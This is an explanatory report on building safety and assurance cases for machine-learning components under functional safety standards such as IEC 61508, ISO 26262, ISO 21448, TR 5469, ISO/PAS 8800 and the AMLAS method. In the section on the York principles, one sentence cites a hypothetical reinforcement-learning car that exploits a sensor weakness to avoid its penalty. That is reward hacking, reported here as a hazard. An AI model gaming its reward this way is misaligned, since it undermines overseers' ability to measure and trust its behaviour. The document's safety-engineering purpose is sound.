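# Assurance cases for introducing AI into safety-critical systems in stages

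## What do functional safety standards require, and what is an assurance case?

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a required property. When the property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. Operators of oil platforms, railways and nuclear plants have written safety cases for decades, and the car industry included them in its safety standard in 2011. Manufacturers now want to use components that learn their behaviour from data, for instance to recognise pedestrians or find tumours on a scan. The safety standards for cars, machinery and medical devices date from when people wrote all software by hand, so the assurance case now has to include much of the reasoning that those standards took for granted.

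Most of these standards derive from IEC 61508, which covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published it in 1998, and the current edition dates from 2010. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes how committees have since adapted it into IEC 61511 for process plants, IEC 62061 for machinery and ISO 26262 for road vehicles.

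### From hazards to safety functions

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system responding correctly to its inputs. In its basic guide to the standard, IEC (2004) gives the example of an electric motor. A sensor that cuts the power before the windings overheat provides functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation protects against the same hazard, but it is not functional safety because it does not respond to inputs.

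Functional safety work begins with hazard and risk analysis. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the spinning drum of a washing machine. A hazardous event exposes someone to that harm, such as the door opening while the drum turns. Analysts ask what can go wrong, how often it happens and how bad the consequences are. They often do this in a workshop with designers, operators and maintenance staff, going through the equipment piece by piece. They then compare the risk with the level that regulators, the company or society will accept. Engineers first try to remove the hazard by changing the design, then use safety functions to reduce the remaining risk.

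IEC's guide uses the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which staff lift to clean the blade. Hazard analysis might show that a brake must act before the cover has risen more than 5 mm, and that the blade must stop within one second. Together these requirements describe the safety function. Risk assessment then determines how dependable the function must be, based on how severe the injury could be, such as a bruise or an amputation, and how often people lift the cover.

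### Random failures and systematic faults

Hardware wears out, as when a relay contact welds shut or a brake lining thins. Engineers call these random hardware failures. They can't predict when a particular part will fail, but they can estimate a failure rate from records of many similar parts.

A systematic fault is a mistake, such as a wrong specification, a missing requirement or a software bug. It is present in every copy of the product and causes a failure whenever certain conditions arise. The ILO Encyclopaedia, published by the International Labour Organization, lists such conditions as a particular combination of inputs or incomplete data from a sensor. Duplication helps much less here, because two copies of the same faulty program will fail together, whereas a second relay can take over from a worn one.

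In an overview of the standard, IEC (2022) cites a study by the UK Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants and machinery. The primary cause was the specification in 44% of cases, design and implementation in 15%, and installation and commissioning in 6%. Almost two thirds of the failures were therefore present before the equipment entered service. With only 34 incidents, the exact shares mean little, but specification errors were the most common cause by a wide margin. According to the same overview, designers in the 1970s concentrated on random hardware failures, and the importance of systematic failures led to the idea of safety integrity levels.

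### How IEC 61508 sets a SIL

A safety integrity level (SIL) expresses how dependable a safety function must be, on a scale from 1 to 4. It applies to one function, from the sensor through the control logic to the brake or valve, rather than to the whole product. Each level corresponds to a range of permitted failure. This is measured in dangerous failures per hour for functions that must act continuously or at least once a year, and as the probability of failure when needed for functions that must act less often.

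| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) | Probability of failure on demand (rare use) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

IEC's guide assigns SIL 2 to the blade guard. If staff lift the cover at least once a year, the guard must have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, or about 114 years, of continuous operation. At SIL 4, the limit is one in about 11,400 years.

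For rarely used functions, the required level depends on how much the risk must be reduced. Lundteigen gives the example of a function with a failure probability of 0.005, or one failure in 200 demands, which is in the SIL 2 range. If a dangerous situation arises once a year, the function reduces the frequency of the hazardous event from once a year to once in 200 years. Some industries exclude SIL 4 because they consider it unrealistic to build and run anything that dependable, while railway signalling relies on it.

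### How ISO 26262 sets an ASIL

Car makers use a different scale, the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D. Analysts rate each hazard in each driving situation for severity, exposure and controllability. Exposure is how likely the car is to be in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. Controllability is how well the driver or other people involved can avoid the harm.

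| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
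| 4 | – | High probability | – |

ISO 26262 combines classes 1 and above using a lookup table, which is equivalent to adding the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower gives "QM", which means that ordinary quality management is enough. A hazard that could kill may therefore receive a low ASIL if the situation is rare or the driver can easily cope. If a hazard's ratings differ between driving situations, it takes the highest one.

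A hazard's rating can depend on how attentive the driver is. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), a study for the US road safety regulator, analysed a generic system that steers a car to keep it in its lane. One hazard was that the system steers too little and the car leaves the road. At 100 to 130 km/h on a divided highway, the car could hit a rigid obstacle (S3), such driving is common (E4) and a distracted driver could not easily recover (C3). These scores add up to 10, so the hazard rates ASIL D. With an attentive driver it rates only ASIL B, although the equipment can be identical. The hazard of steering too much rated ASIL D even with an attentive driver.

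Becker and colleagues found no clear guidance in the standard on controllability in highly automated vehicles, some of which have no steering wheel or pedals, so they assumed the worst class, C3. Such ratings remain matters of judgement. To make them more consistent, the engineering association SAE publishes *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023), which gives a method with example results for systems that control a vehicle's motion.

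### What the levels mean for software

Software does not wear out, so all its failures are systematic. How often a program fails in service depends on which mistakes it contains and how often inputs expose them. Developers cannot calculate this rate from the design the way they can for a relay, because they would fix any mistakes they knew about. They also cannot rely on testing to find every mistake. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005) acknowledges that complexity makes it impossible in practice to test all possible behaviour.

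IEC 61508 deals with this by attaching development methods to each safety integrity level (SIL). The standard's guidance provides a technique for calculating the probability of hardware failure, but for software it provides worked examples of how to apply tables of methods (IEC, 2010). If a table marks a method as "highly recommended", developers who leave it out must explain why. In Lundteigen's adaptation of one such table, a strongly typed programming language, which lets the compiler catch many errors, is highly recommended at every level. Systematic checking of error-prone parts of the language is highly recommended only at SIL 3 and 4.

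Manufacturers turn these tables into rules for their own products. The engineering company ABB, for example, permits one graphical programming language for its safety controllers only up to SIL 2. It permits a text-based language up to SIL 3, but without loops.

Treating software as good enough for SIL 3 because the team used these methods is a convention. Experts chose the methods because they expected them to prevent or reveal mistakes, and no calculation connects a row in the table to a number of failures per hour. The convention is reasonable for code that people can specify, read and review, but it is much less useful when there is little code to read.

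### Where safety cases come from

A developer can follow every row of these tables without setting out why the finished machine is safe. The United Kingdom made that kind of explanation a legal duty for offshore operators after the Piper Alpha disaster. On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the North Sea oil platform and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that the operator of every offshore installation submit a safety case to the regulator. Regulations introduced in 1992 required operators to demonstrate that they had identified the major hazards and controlled the risks, whereas earlier rules had largely prescribed particular equipment and inspections. The nuclear industry already had a similar practice.

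Safety cases later spread to transport. The European standard for railway signalling, EN 50129, required one before the car industry did. In 2011, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adapted IEC 61508 to road vehicles as ISO 26262, which requires developers to produce a safety case. The evidence in the safety case comes largely from other documents the standard requires, such as the hazard analysis and test reports.

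Turning those documents into an argument takes some work, because ISO 26262 mostly prescribes a process. In *Principles for Systematic Development of an Assurance Case Template from ISO 26262*, Chowdhury, Lin and colleagues convert each step of the process into a claim. Where one step depends on another, they reverse the order, so that the last step becomes the top claim. The claim that the ASIL is correct, for instance, rests on three others, that the analysts estimated severity, exposure and controllability correctly. The researchers consider completeness one of the hardest things to argue. A claim that the design deals with all hazards is useful only if the analysts found them all, so Chowdhury and colleagues insist on a separately supported claim about why further hazards are unlikely.

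### What an assurance case contains

The international standard *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2, 2022) gives the general definition of an assurance case as an auditable artefact that provides a "convincing and sound argument" for a claim, using tangible evidence and within a given context. An argument is sound, in the logical sense, if its conclusion follows from its premises and those premises are true. Whether it is convincing depends on whether the reader judges the evidence sufficient. Much criticism of safety cases stems from the fact that an argument can be convincing without being sound.

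ISO/IEC/IEEE also name the main sources of doubt. The inference from the supporting claims may be invalid, the context may be wrong or too narrow, and the evidence may be irrelevant or untrustworthy. Developers should start the case early and maintain it for as long as the system exists, because changes to the system's design, use or surroundings can undermine the assumptions.

Many authors draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), maintained by SCSC, a British association of safety engineers, defines six core elements. A goal states a claim. A strategy explains how a group of smaller claims supports a larger one. A solution refers to an item of evidence. Context sets the scope, an assumption is a statement the author deliberately leaves unproven,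 and a justification gives the reason for a choice. Solid-headed arrows show support, and hollow-headed arrows attach context, assumptions and justifications. No claim may support itself, even indirectly.

The London consultancy Adelard developed a simpler form called claims, arguments, evidence (CAE). Claims correspond roughly to GSN goals, arguments to strategies, and evidence to solutions. The UK Ministry of Defence's ASEMS guidance, *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, likewise treats GSN and claim trees as similar ways to explain how evidence supports a top-level claim.

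A small GSN argument for the blade guard needs only five nodes:

- Goal 1: The guard prevents operators from touching a moving blade during routine cleaning.
- Goal 2, supporting Goal 1: When someone lifts the cover by 5 mm, the blade stops within one second.
- Goal 3, supporting Goal 1: The guard fails dangerously less than once in a million hours.
- Solution 1, supporting Goal 2: Records of stopping-time tests.
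- Solution 2, supporting Goal 3: An analysis of how each switch, contactor and brake part can fail, with the combined failure rate.

A reviewer can now challenge the argument at specific points. Goals 2 and 3 establish Goal 1 only if nobody can reach the blade from another side. "Routine cleaning" leaves out repairs with the cover removed. The stopping times may have been measured on a new brake, and a worn one may take longer than a second. Answering each objection requires more evidence, an explicit assumption or a narrower claim. GSN makes such gaps easier to find, but SCSC stress that using it does not make an argument true.

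Solution 2 is feasible because the guard is simple. According to the IEC, a system of switches and contactors like this one can count as low-complexity, meaning that engineers know how each component can fail and can determine completely how the system behaves when one does.

### Learned components and operational design domains

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data, not from hand-written rules. To build a pedestrian detector, for example, engineers collect many images and label the people in them. A training program then adjusts the numerical parameters of a neural network, often many millions of them, until its outputs match the labels closely enough. Lundteigen points out that the data therefore serve as an implicit specification, vaguer than the explicit one for a conventional safety system. Standards bodies have begun to address this in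 ISO/IEC TR 5469 for functional safety in general and ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles.

Such a detector can also miss a pedestrian in fog even when all its parts work. ISO 26262 concerns malfunctions. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the standard's part on hazard analysis, explicitly excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems, meaning how well they work when nothing is broken.

A learned component's performance depends heavily on whether its operating conditions resemble those in its training data. Developers of automated vehicles state the intended conditions as an operational design domain (ODD), which covers factors such as place, weather, speed and traffic. A shuttle's ODD might be mapped streets in a single district, in daylight, without snow and at no more than 40 km/h. In a GSN diagram, the ODD appears as context attached to the top goal, and it limits every claim beneath it.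 A narrow ODD leaves fewer situations for the assurance case to cover, but the developer must show that the vehicle stays inside it and responds safely if, for example, snow starts to fall halfway through a trip.

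## Why do learned components not fit these standards, and what has been added for them?

Safety standards for software assume that developers can reason from a hazard, through written requirements, to code that people can check. In 2013 Richard Hawkins, Ibrahim Habli and Tim Kelly of the University of York condensed this reasoning into what they called the "4+1" software safety principles:

1. Developers define safety requirements that address the software's contribution to hazards.
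2. They preserve the intent of those requirements when breaking them down into more detailed ones.
3. They show that the software satisfies the requirements.
4. They identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour that the software's own design introduces.
5. (The "+1") Their confidence in the first four matches the software's contribution to risk.

All five run into trouble when the software is a neural network, such as one that recognises pedestrians for an emergency braking system.

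### Where each principle breaks down

Engineers can write the requirement "detect every pedestrian within 10 metres", but they cannot completely specify what a pedestrian is. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, try out some partial definitions. An upright figure with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head is almost certainly a pedestrian, but this definition misses someone in a wheelchair or someone whose head is hidden. Pedestrians are also less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall, but this doesn't distinguish them from most dustbins. Such partial specifications are still useful, because a program can use them to reject a "pedestrian" that is 3 metres tall. However, they don't satisfy Principle 1 as ISO 26262 applies it, because the standard's development process assumes complete requirements. Salay and Czarnecki therefore propose that developers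 use machine learning only where a complete specification is impossible. "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" is precise enough for conventional programming.

In conventional software, an engineer can trace a requirement through the architecture to particular functions and lines of code, which is how developers meet Principle 2. O'Brien (2025), in *AI & Safety in Automotive Applications*, a presentation for the assessment company exida, points out that nobody can trace a requirement to its implementation inside a neural network. Developers can trace it only as far as the training data, where they can specify, for example, how many images must show wheelchair users at night. Training may still fail to preserve the requirement's intent because it usually minimises an average error. If every error has the same weight, missing a child 5 metres ahead counts no more than missing an adult 80 metres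 away.

Principle 3 requires evidence that the software meets its requirements. Reading a network's millions of numerical parameters reveals very little, so most of the evidence has to come from tests, and a network usually fails some of them. ISO 26262 accepts a very low rate of random hardware failures but treats every failed software test as serious, because developers can correct a known error. They cannot correct a single wrong detection in a network by editing a line of code, so they have to retrain the network. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) warn in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that retraining can produce a structurally different network even if its behaviour is similar. This makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment.

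Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, propose treating the network's errors like hardware failures and assigning the network part of the dangerous failures that its SIL permits. At SIL 2, for example, hardware and network together would have to stay below one dangerous failure per million hours. This fits the arithmetic of IEC 61508, but it depends on a trustworthy estimate of the network's error rate, weighted by how much each error matters. Braband and Schäbe illustrate the difficulty with four data sets that Francis Anscombe constructed in 1973. By the usual statistics, a straight line fits all four equally well, although one set follows a curve and a single point determines the slope of another. Their worked example avoids the problem by assuming that the engineer already knows the true statistical model, which is never the case for images of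 streets.

To find unintended behaviour, as Principle 4 requires, engineers often measure code coverage, the share of a program's instructions that the tests have executed. A typical image-recognition network puts every picture through the same multiplications and additions, so a single test image can execute nearly all the code. But the hazardous behaviour lies in the parameters. A network might associate a picture's average brightness with pedestrians because the two happened to coincide in the training images, and then pass tests for the wrong reason. Salay and colleagues give the example of a car that learns by trial and error and receives a penalty for driving too close to others. It might learn to exploit a weakness in its sensors that keeps the penalty from registering. They also describe a hazard that involves no malfunction, in which assistance works so well that the driver stops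 paying attention.

The fifth principle underlies SILs and ASILs. A developer of conventional software moving from ASIL B to ASIL D can look up which additional methods to use. Machine learning had no comparable list in 2018, when Salay and Czarnecki wrote that there was not yet consensus on most of its good practices.

### How many of the old methods still apply?

Salay and his co-authors went through the software part of ISO 26262 method by method. Their counts are now mainly of historical interest because they cover the first edition, from 2011, and techniques for checking neural networks have developed since.

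In the 2017 review, Salay and colleagues counted 75 techniques, 34 of which apply to individual software units. They sorted these 34 by whether they work for machine learning unchanged, need adapting or do not apply. Testing values at the edge of the permitted range works unchanged because the tester does not need to see inside the component. A walk-through, in which colleagues read the code together, needs adapting. About 40% of the unit-level techniques do not apply, including the rule against using one variable name for several purposes, which has no equivalent in a network. Many of the highly recommended techniques did carry over, but mostly at the lower ASILs, where the risk is smallest.

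The 2018 review covered 83 methods and separated two obstacles, the lack of a complete specification and the difficulty of interpreting a trained model. For each obstacle, Salay and Czarnecki calculated how much of the standard's verification and testing remained usable. Verification here means checking a design by review or analysis, without necessarily running it. A highly recommended method counts twice as much as a recommended one:

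score = (total weight of the methods that still apply) ÷ (total weight of all the methods)

Suppose a table contains one highly recommended method and two recommended ones, and only the first still applies. The score is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. The averages over the four ASILs were:

| Situation | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the model | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Specification available, but people cannot interpret the model | 0.26 | 0.97 |

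An opaque model hardly affects testing, as long as the tester knows the right answer, but it rules out about three quarters of verification methods. A neural-network pedestrian detector is usually opaque and also lacks a full specification of the right answers. The table doesn't cover this combination, but a method that fails under either obstacle also fails under both, so at most 26% of verification methods and 52% of testing methods would remain. Partial specifications can make some of the lost methods usable again.

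These scores weight every method in a category equally and measure only whether a method applies, not how many mistakes it would find. They are a reasonable guide to how much of the standard needs replacing, but they do not measure how unsafe a learned component is.

### Artificial intelligence in IEC 61508

In the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, one row in the table of software architecture methods covers artificial intelligence for fault correction. *AI at work* (2021) notes that the standard makes no recommendation for or against the technique at SIL 1. At SIL 2, 3 and 4 the entry is "NR" (not recommended), so a developer who uses the technique must justify the choice.

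This row is narrower than a ban on machine learning in safety functions, although engineers sometimes read it as one. The standard's explanation describes AI that forecasts faults, corrects them and supports maintenance, using rules that developers might derive "directly from the specifications". That description fits the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s better than a network trained on images. Braband and Schäbe, who work for the train maker Siemens Mobility and the inspection company TÜV Rheinland, read the row as a warning against control systems that change themselves unpredictably after a fault. They consider it no obstacle to a learned component that carries out the control function itself, because such a component would not be a reaction to a fault.

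Even that reading helps a developer little. IEC 61508 still requires predictable behaviour, and Braband and Schäbe have to reinterpret this as statistically predictable behaviour. *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, by the German occupational safety body KAN, concludes that the standard contains no usable information on the subject. A manufacturer who wants to use a learned component in a safety function therefore has to look elsewhere for guidance.

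### ISO 21448 and harm without a fault

The car industry first dealt with a related problem, which is that a system can be unsafe even when nothing in it malfunctions. In March 2018 an Uber test car in automated mode killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its design did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The sensors and computers were working, so an analysis of malfunctions would have found nothing wrong with them.

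ISO 21448, "Safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers cases like this. ISO published it as a preliminary specification in 2019 and as a full standard in 2022. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) summarises SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies or from misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee.

A functional insufficiency is a shortcoming in a system's specification or performance that can cause harm even when nothing is broken. Uber's failure to plan for people crossing mid-block was an insufficiency of specification. A camera that cannot pick out a dark coat at dusk has an insufficiency of performance. Such a shortcoming can cause harm only when a triggering condition occurs, such as a person crossing mid-block. Engineers therefore have to look for dangerous combinations of system weaknesses and road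 situations.

The standard divides driving scenarios into four groups, depending on whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers reduce the known hazardous scenarios by improving the system or restricting its operational design domain (ODD), for example by excluding driving at dusk. They search for unknown hazardous scenarios through analysis, simulation and road tests. They cannot count the scenarios they have not found, so they have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. How far test mileage can support that argument is a statistical question.

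ISO 21448 suits learned components well because it allows for imperfect performance, but it applies mainly to the vehicle as a whole. Salay and Czarnecki observed in 2018, when the standard was still in preparation, that it had no counterpart to ISO 26262's detailed requirements for developing software. Engineers could use it to establish that a detector's weakness at dusk was dangerous, but it contained little guidance on how to collect training images or when to stop training.

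### How ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies AI

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (January 2024), known as TR 5469, gives general guidance for all industries. As a technical report, it informs developers but contains no requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools that help develop safety functions. The Indian edition, Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), reproduces it unchanged.

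Its central idea is to classify AI in two ways. The usage level, from A1 to D, depends on what the AI does and how it can affect a safety function. The technology class, from I to III, depends on how well existing methods can establish the properties that the safety function needs:

- In Class I, developers can build and review the technology using existing functional safety standards.
- In Class II, existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
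- In Class III, existing standards are not enough and nobody knows additional methods that would be.

The table below gives the consequence of each combination.

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: AI in the safety-related system, able to make automated decisions about its function | Existing standards | Existing concepts plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
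| A2: AI in the safety-related system, without such decisions, e.g. for diagnostics | Existing standards | Existing concepts plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
| B1: AI used only in development, where automated decisions about the developed function are possible | Existing standards | Existing concepts plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
| B2: AI used only in development, without such decisions | Existing standards | Existing concepts plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
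| C: AI outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | Existing standards | Existing concepts plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
| D: AI outside the safety function and separated so that it has no effect on it | Existing concepts | Existing concepts | Existing concepts |

Five of the six rows have the same entries. The additional requirements may differ between A1 and C, but TR 5469 leaves developers to work them out. The largest practical difference is that the AI may continue learning in service only at level D. At the levels above it, training must end before the system enters service.

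The blade guard from the previous section illustrates the top of the table. Suppose the manufacturer adds a camera and a neural network that applies the brake when it recognises a hand near the blade. If the safety case relies on this function, the network is at level A1. It belongs to Class II if the manufacturer can identify enough additional methods to support the claim. Otherwise it belongs to Class III, and TR 5469 offers no way to support the claim.

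A model that only detects wear in the guard's brake and warns the maintenance staff would be at level A2 if it formed part of the safety-related system. TR 5469 notes that how a diagnostic function is assessed can change with the function's importance. If the warning is the only way to discover a worn brake, a missed warning could leave the machine unable to stop the blade in time.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a model that its designers place at level D. The model predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread through an enclosed space and displays the result to operators. A separate emergency shutdown system, built with conventional safety logic, can act without the model. The level D classification lets the designers use existing risk reduction measures and update the model in service.

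That placement depends on how operators use the predictions as well as on separate wiring. An operator who trusts a reassuring prediction might delay ventilating the space, so that the shutdown system has to act more often. TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system must act, and the report allows either C or D for a tool that advises a human supervisor. A safety case for the hydrogen system would therefore have to show that a wrong prediction cannot make the operators' actions more dangerous. Otherwise, the model would have to be classed as level C and could no longer be updated in service.

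A single product can also contain more than one class of technology. The program libraries that carry out a network's arithmetic are ordinary code, which developers can review under IEC 61508, so they belong to Class I. The trained model that runs on them is more likely to be in Class II or III. An annex to TR 5469 reviews IEC 61508's software tables with this distinction in mind and finds that many rows still apply. Rules on programming languages suit the libraries but are very difficult to apply to the model, and formal proof is hardly possible for a whole AI system. The annex looks more favourable than Salay and Czarnecki's scores partly because it covers the conventional elements as well as the trained model.

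For Class II, TR 5469 divides the work into three stages: acquiring data, deriving a model from the data and from human knowledge, and using that model to produce outputs. At each stage, developers choose the properties they need, identify methods that achieve them and set acceptance criteria. For the hand detector, a criterion in the first stage might set how many images must show gloved hands, and one in the third might limit how long the network takes to respond. Developers then need to argue that meeting all these criteria makes the risk acceptable, and TR 5469 suggests an assurance case as one way to present that argument.

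### How ISO/PAS 8800 puts the assurance argument first

For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), now calls for this argument. It extends ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers functional insufficiencies. According to its introduction, AI has so many uses and changes so quickly that it is "not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. The specification instead concentrates on helping each project build its own assurance argument.

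Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025) write in *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace* that engineers use ISO 26262 to check whether they have implemented the specified function correctly, and ISO 21448 to check whether that function is safe enough. They say ISO/PAS 8800 adds the question of whether engineers can trust the AI system's decisions. Unlike ISO 21448, it also covers AI that does not perceive the vehicle's surroundings, such as a model that optimises an engine's performance.

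The main work is in clauses 7 to 15:

| Clause | Subject | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Safety management | A reference life cycle for AI safety, including repeated rounds of development |
| 8 | Assurance arguments | Context, categories of evidence, the roles of numerical targets and qualitative reasoning, and evaluation of the argument |
| 9 | Safety requirements | Refined requirements for the AI system, a definition of its possible inputs, and metrics and thresholds |
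| 10 | Technology and design | Choice of AI technology, architecture and development measures |
| 11 | Data | Safety analysis, requirements, design, verification, validation and maintenance of datasets |
| 12 | Verification and validation | Tests of the AI component alone and within the system, both virtual and physical |
| 13 | Safety analysis | Analysis of possible errors and insufficiencies, including those that tests reveal |
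| 14 | Operation | Field data, periodic re-evaluation of the argument, retraining and renewed approval |
| 15 | Tools | Confidence in the frameworks and software used to build and train the model |

For the pedestrian detector, the team would follow clause 9 by turning "detect pedestrians" into measurable requirements, such as a maximum miss rate for each range of distances. Under clause 11 the team would check that the images cover the ODD, and under clause 12 it would test the miss rate statistically. For the safety analysis in clause 13, O'Brien lists established techniques such as failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers identify possible failures and work out the consequences of each. Clause 14 requires a process for finding and evaluating safety-related events on the road. These clauses replace much of what the first four York principles took from written specifications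 and readable code.

O'Brien describes one way to connect the tests with the ODD. The team measures the detector's failure rate in each context and weights it by how likely the context is:

overall failure rate = sum over all contexts of (failure rate in the context × probability of the context)

Suppose the detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians by day and 1% at night. If 20% of encounters happen at night, it misses 0.28% overall. If the operator extends the service into the evening and the night share rises to 60%, the miss rate more than doubles to 0.64%, although the network is unchanged. The result also depends on which contexts the team chooses. If fog matters and the team did not test in it, the result will be wrong, and the formula will not show the error.

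ISO/PAS 8800 does not specify how much evidence is enough for a given risk, which is the subject of the fifth York principle. O'Brien, whose employer sells assessments of this kind, reports that the industry has not yet agreed on how to demonstrate an acceptable level of AI risk, and that it can be unclear how to meet the requirements on data. This openness leaves room for new techniques, but it also means that two competent assessors could reach different conclusions about the same detector. An annex gives an example of how to structure an argument, and researchers have since applied the specification to a stop-sign detector.

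The specification does not cover hazard analysis for the vehicle. Developers still do that under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, so any hazard they miss will also be missing from the AI system's requirements. Little of the specification is specific to cars, and Joyce and colleagues, who work for the safety consultancy Critical Systems Labs, recommend it to other industries as an interim solution.

### UL 4600

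The American standards organisation UL took a similar approach earlier with UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, first published in 2020. It requires a safety case for the whole product, including any learned components. It also contains long lists of topics that the safety case must address, which help a reviewer notice what the developer has left out. Braband and Schäbe, commenting on the 2019 draft, found that it set out what to argue but not how. The draft's preface stated that conformance does not guarantee a safe vehicle, and described the aim as a repeatable assessment of how thorough the safety case is.

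### New editions

ISO and IEC are turning TR 5469 into a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which can contain requirements. BSI, the British standards body, describes it as the joint work of the international committee on AI and the committee responsible for functional safety. The specification covers the same three uses of AI as TR 5469. Part 1 is to contain requirements, part 2 guidance and part 3 examples. The latest recorded step for *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* is the committee vote that closed on 11 April 2026. The committee stage comes before final approval, so manufacturers cannot yet treat the draft as settled.

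Plans for IEC 61508 itself have changed. While TR 5469 was still in preparation, KAN reported that the ongoing revision of IEC 61508 made no provision for AI. TR 5469 has since stated that the row on AI for fault correction is under review for future editions. In September 2025, O'Brien expected the next edition to include the contents of TR 5469 as requirements. Until it appears, the 2010 edition applies, which lists AI for fault correction as "not recommended" at SIL 2 to 4.

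ISO 26262 is in its second edition, from 2018, and car makers use ISO/PAS 8800 alongside it. Under ISO's rules, a publicly available specification (PAS) lasts at most six years, so ISO must either convert ISO/PAS 8800 into another kind of document or withdraw it by the end of 2030.

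## How is a safety argument for a learned component built?

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves developers to build their own assurance argument, and researchers at the University of York have developed a method for this. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) published the first version in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) give the current version in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* and demonstrate it on a stop-sign detector for a self-driving car. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for the British standards body BSI, applies ISO/PAS 8800 to the same detector. The example is illustrative and lacks some of the numbers a real case would need, but it covers every step of the argument.

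### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS consists of 18 activities in six stages, which the team carries out while developing the component. The activities produce artefacts, such as documents, data sets and test results. At the end of each stage, the team uses these artefacts to fill in a safety argument pattern, a GSN diagram with blanks for project details. Together, the completed patterns form the safety case for the component.

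| Stage | What the team does | Main artefacts | Claim they support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Works out which of the vehicle's safety requirements the component must meet, and in what surroundings | Descriptions of the component, vehicle and environment; allocated safety requirements | The component meets its allocated requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Requirements | Translates the allocated requirements into measurable ones | Machine learning requirements; results of expert review or simulation | The measurable requirements capture the intent of the allocated ones |
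| 3. Data | Specifies, collects and checks the data | Data requirements and their justification; three data sets; validation results | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model |
| 4. Learning | Trains candidate models, tests them and chooses one | The model; development log; internal test results | The team developed the model appropriately, and it passes the internal tests |
| 5. Verification | Has independent people test the model on new data | Verification results; justification of the verification data | The model meets its requirements on inputs that its developers never used |
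| 6. Deployment | Installs the model in the vehicle, tests it there and plans how to monitor it | Log of assumptions; integration test results | The component still meets its allocated requirements in the real system |

Teams usually go through the stages several times. If the model fails its verification tests in fog, for example, they may have to collect more fog images and retrain it. The patterns save work and spread good practice, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it does not fit can be dangerous.

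Like ISO/PAS 8800, AMLAS takes the vehicle's hazard analysis as given, and the first pattern includes this as an assumption. York's companion method, SACE, works at a level above AMLAS and covers the whole system in eight stages, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*. AMLAS is mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, but *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to models that learn by trial and error. Teams have also applied AMLAS outside cars, in health care and to a wildfire alert system.

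### Scoping the stop-sign detector

The argument for the stop-sign detector starts from a limit on how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles of driving. The team could base this limit on how well a careful and competent human driver does. Dividing the limit by the number of stop signs the car will encounter in that distance gives the permitted probability of missing any one sign. If the limit were one miss per 1,000 miles and the car encountered 200 signs, it would be allowed to miss 0.5% of them.

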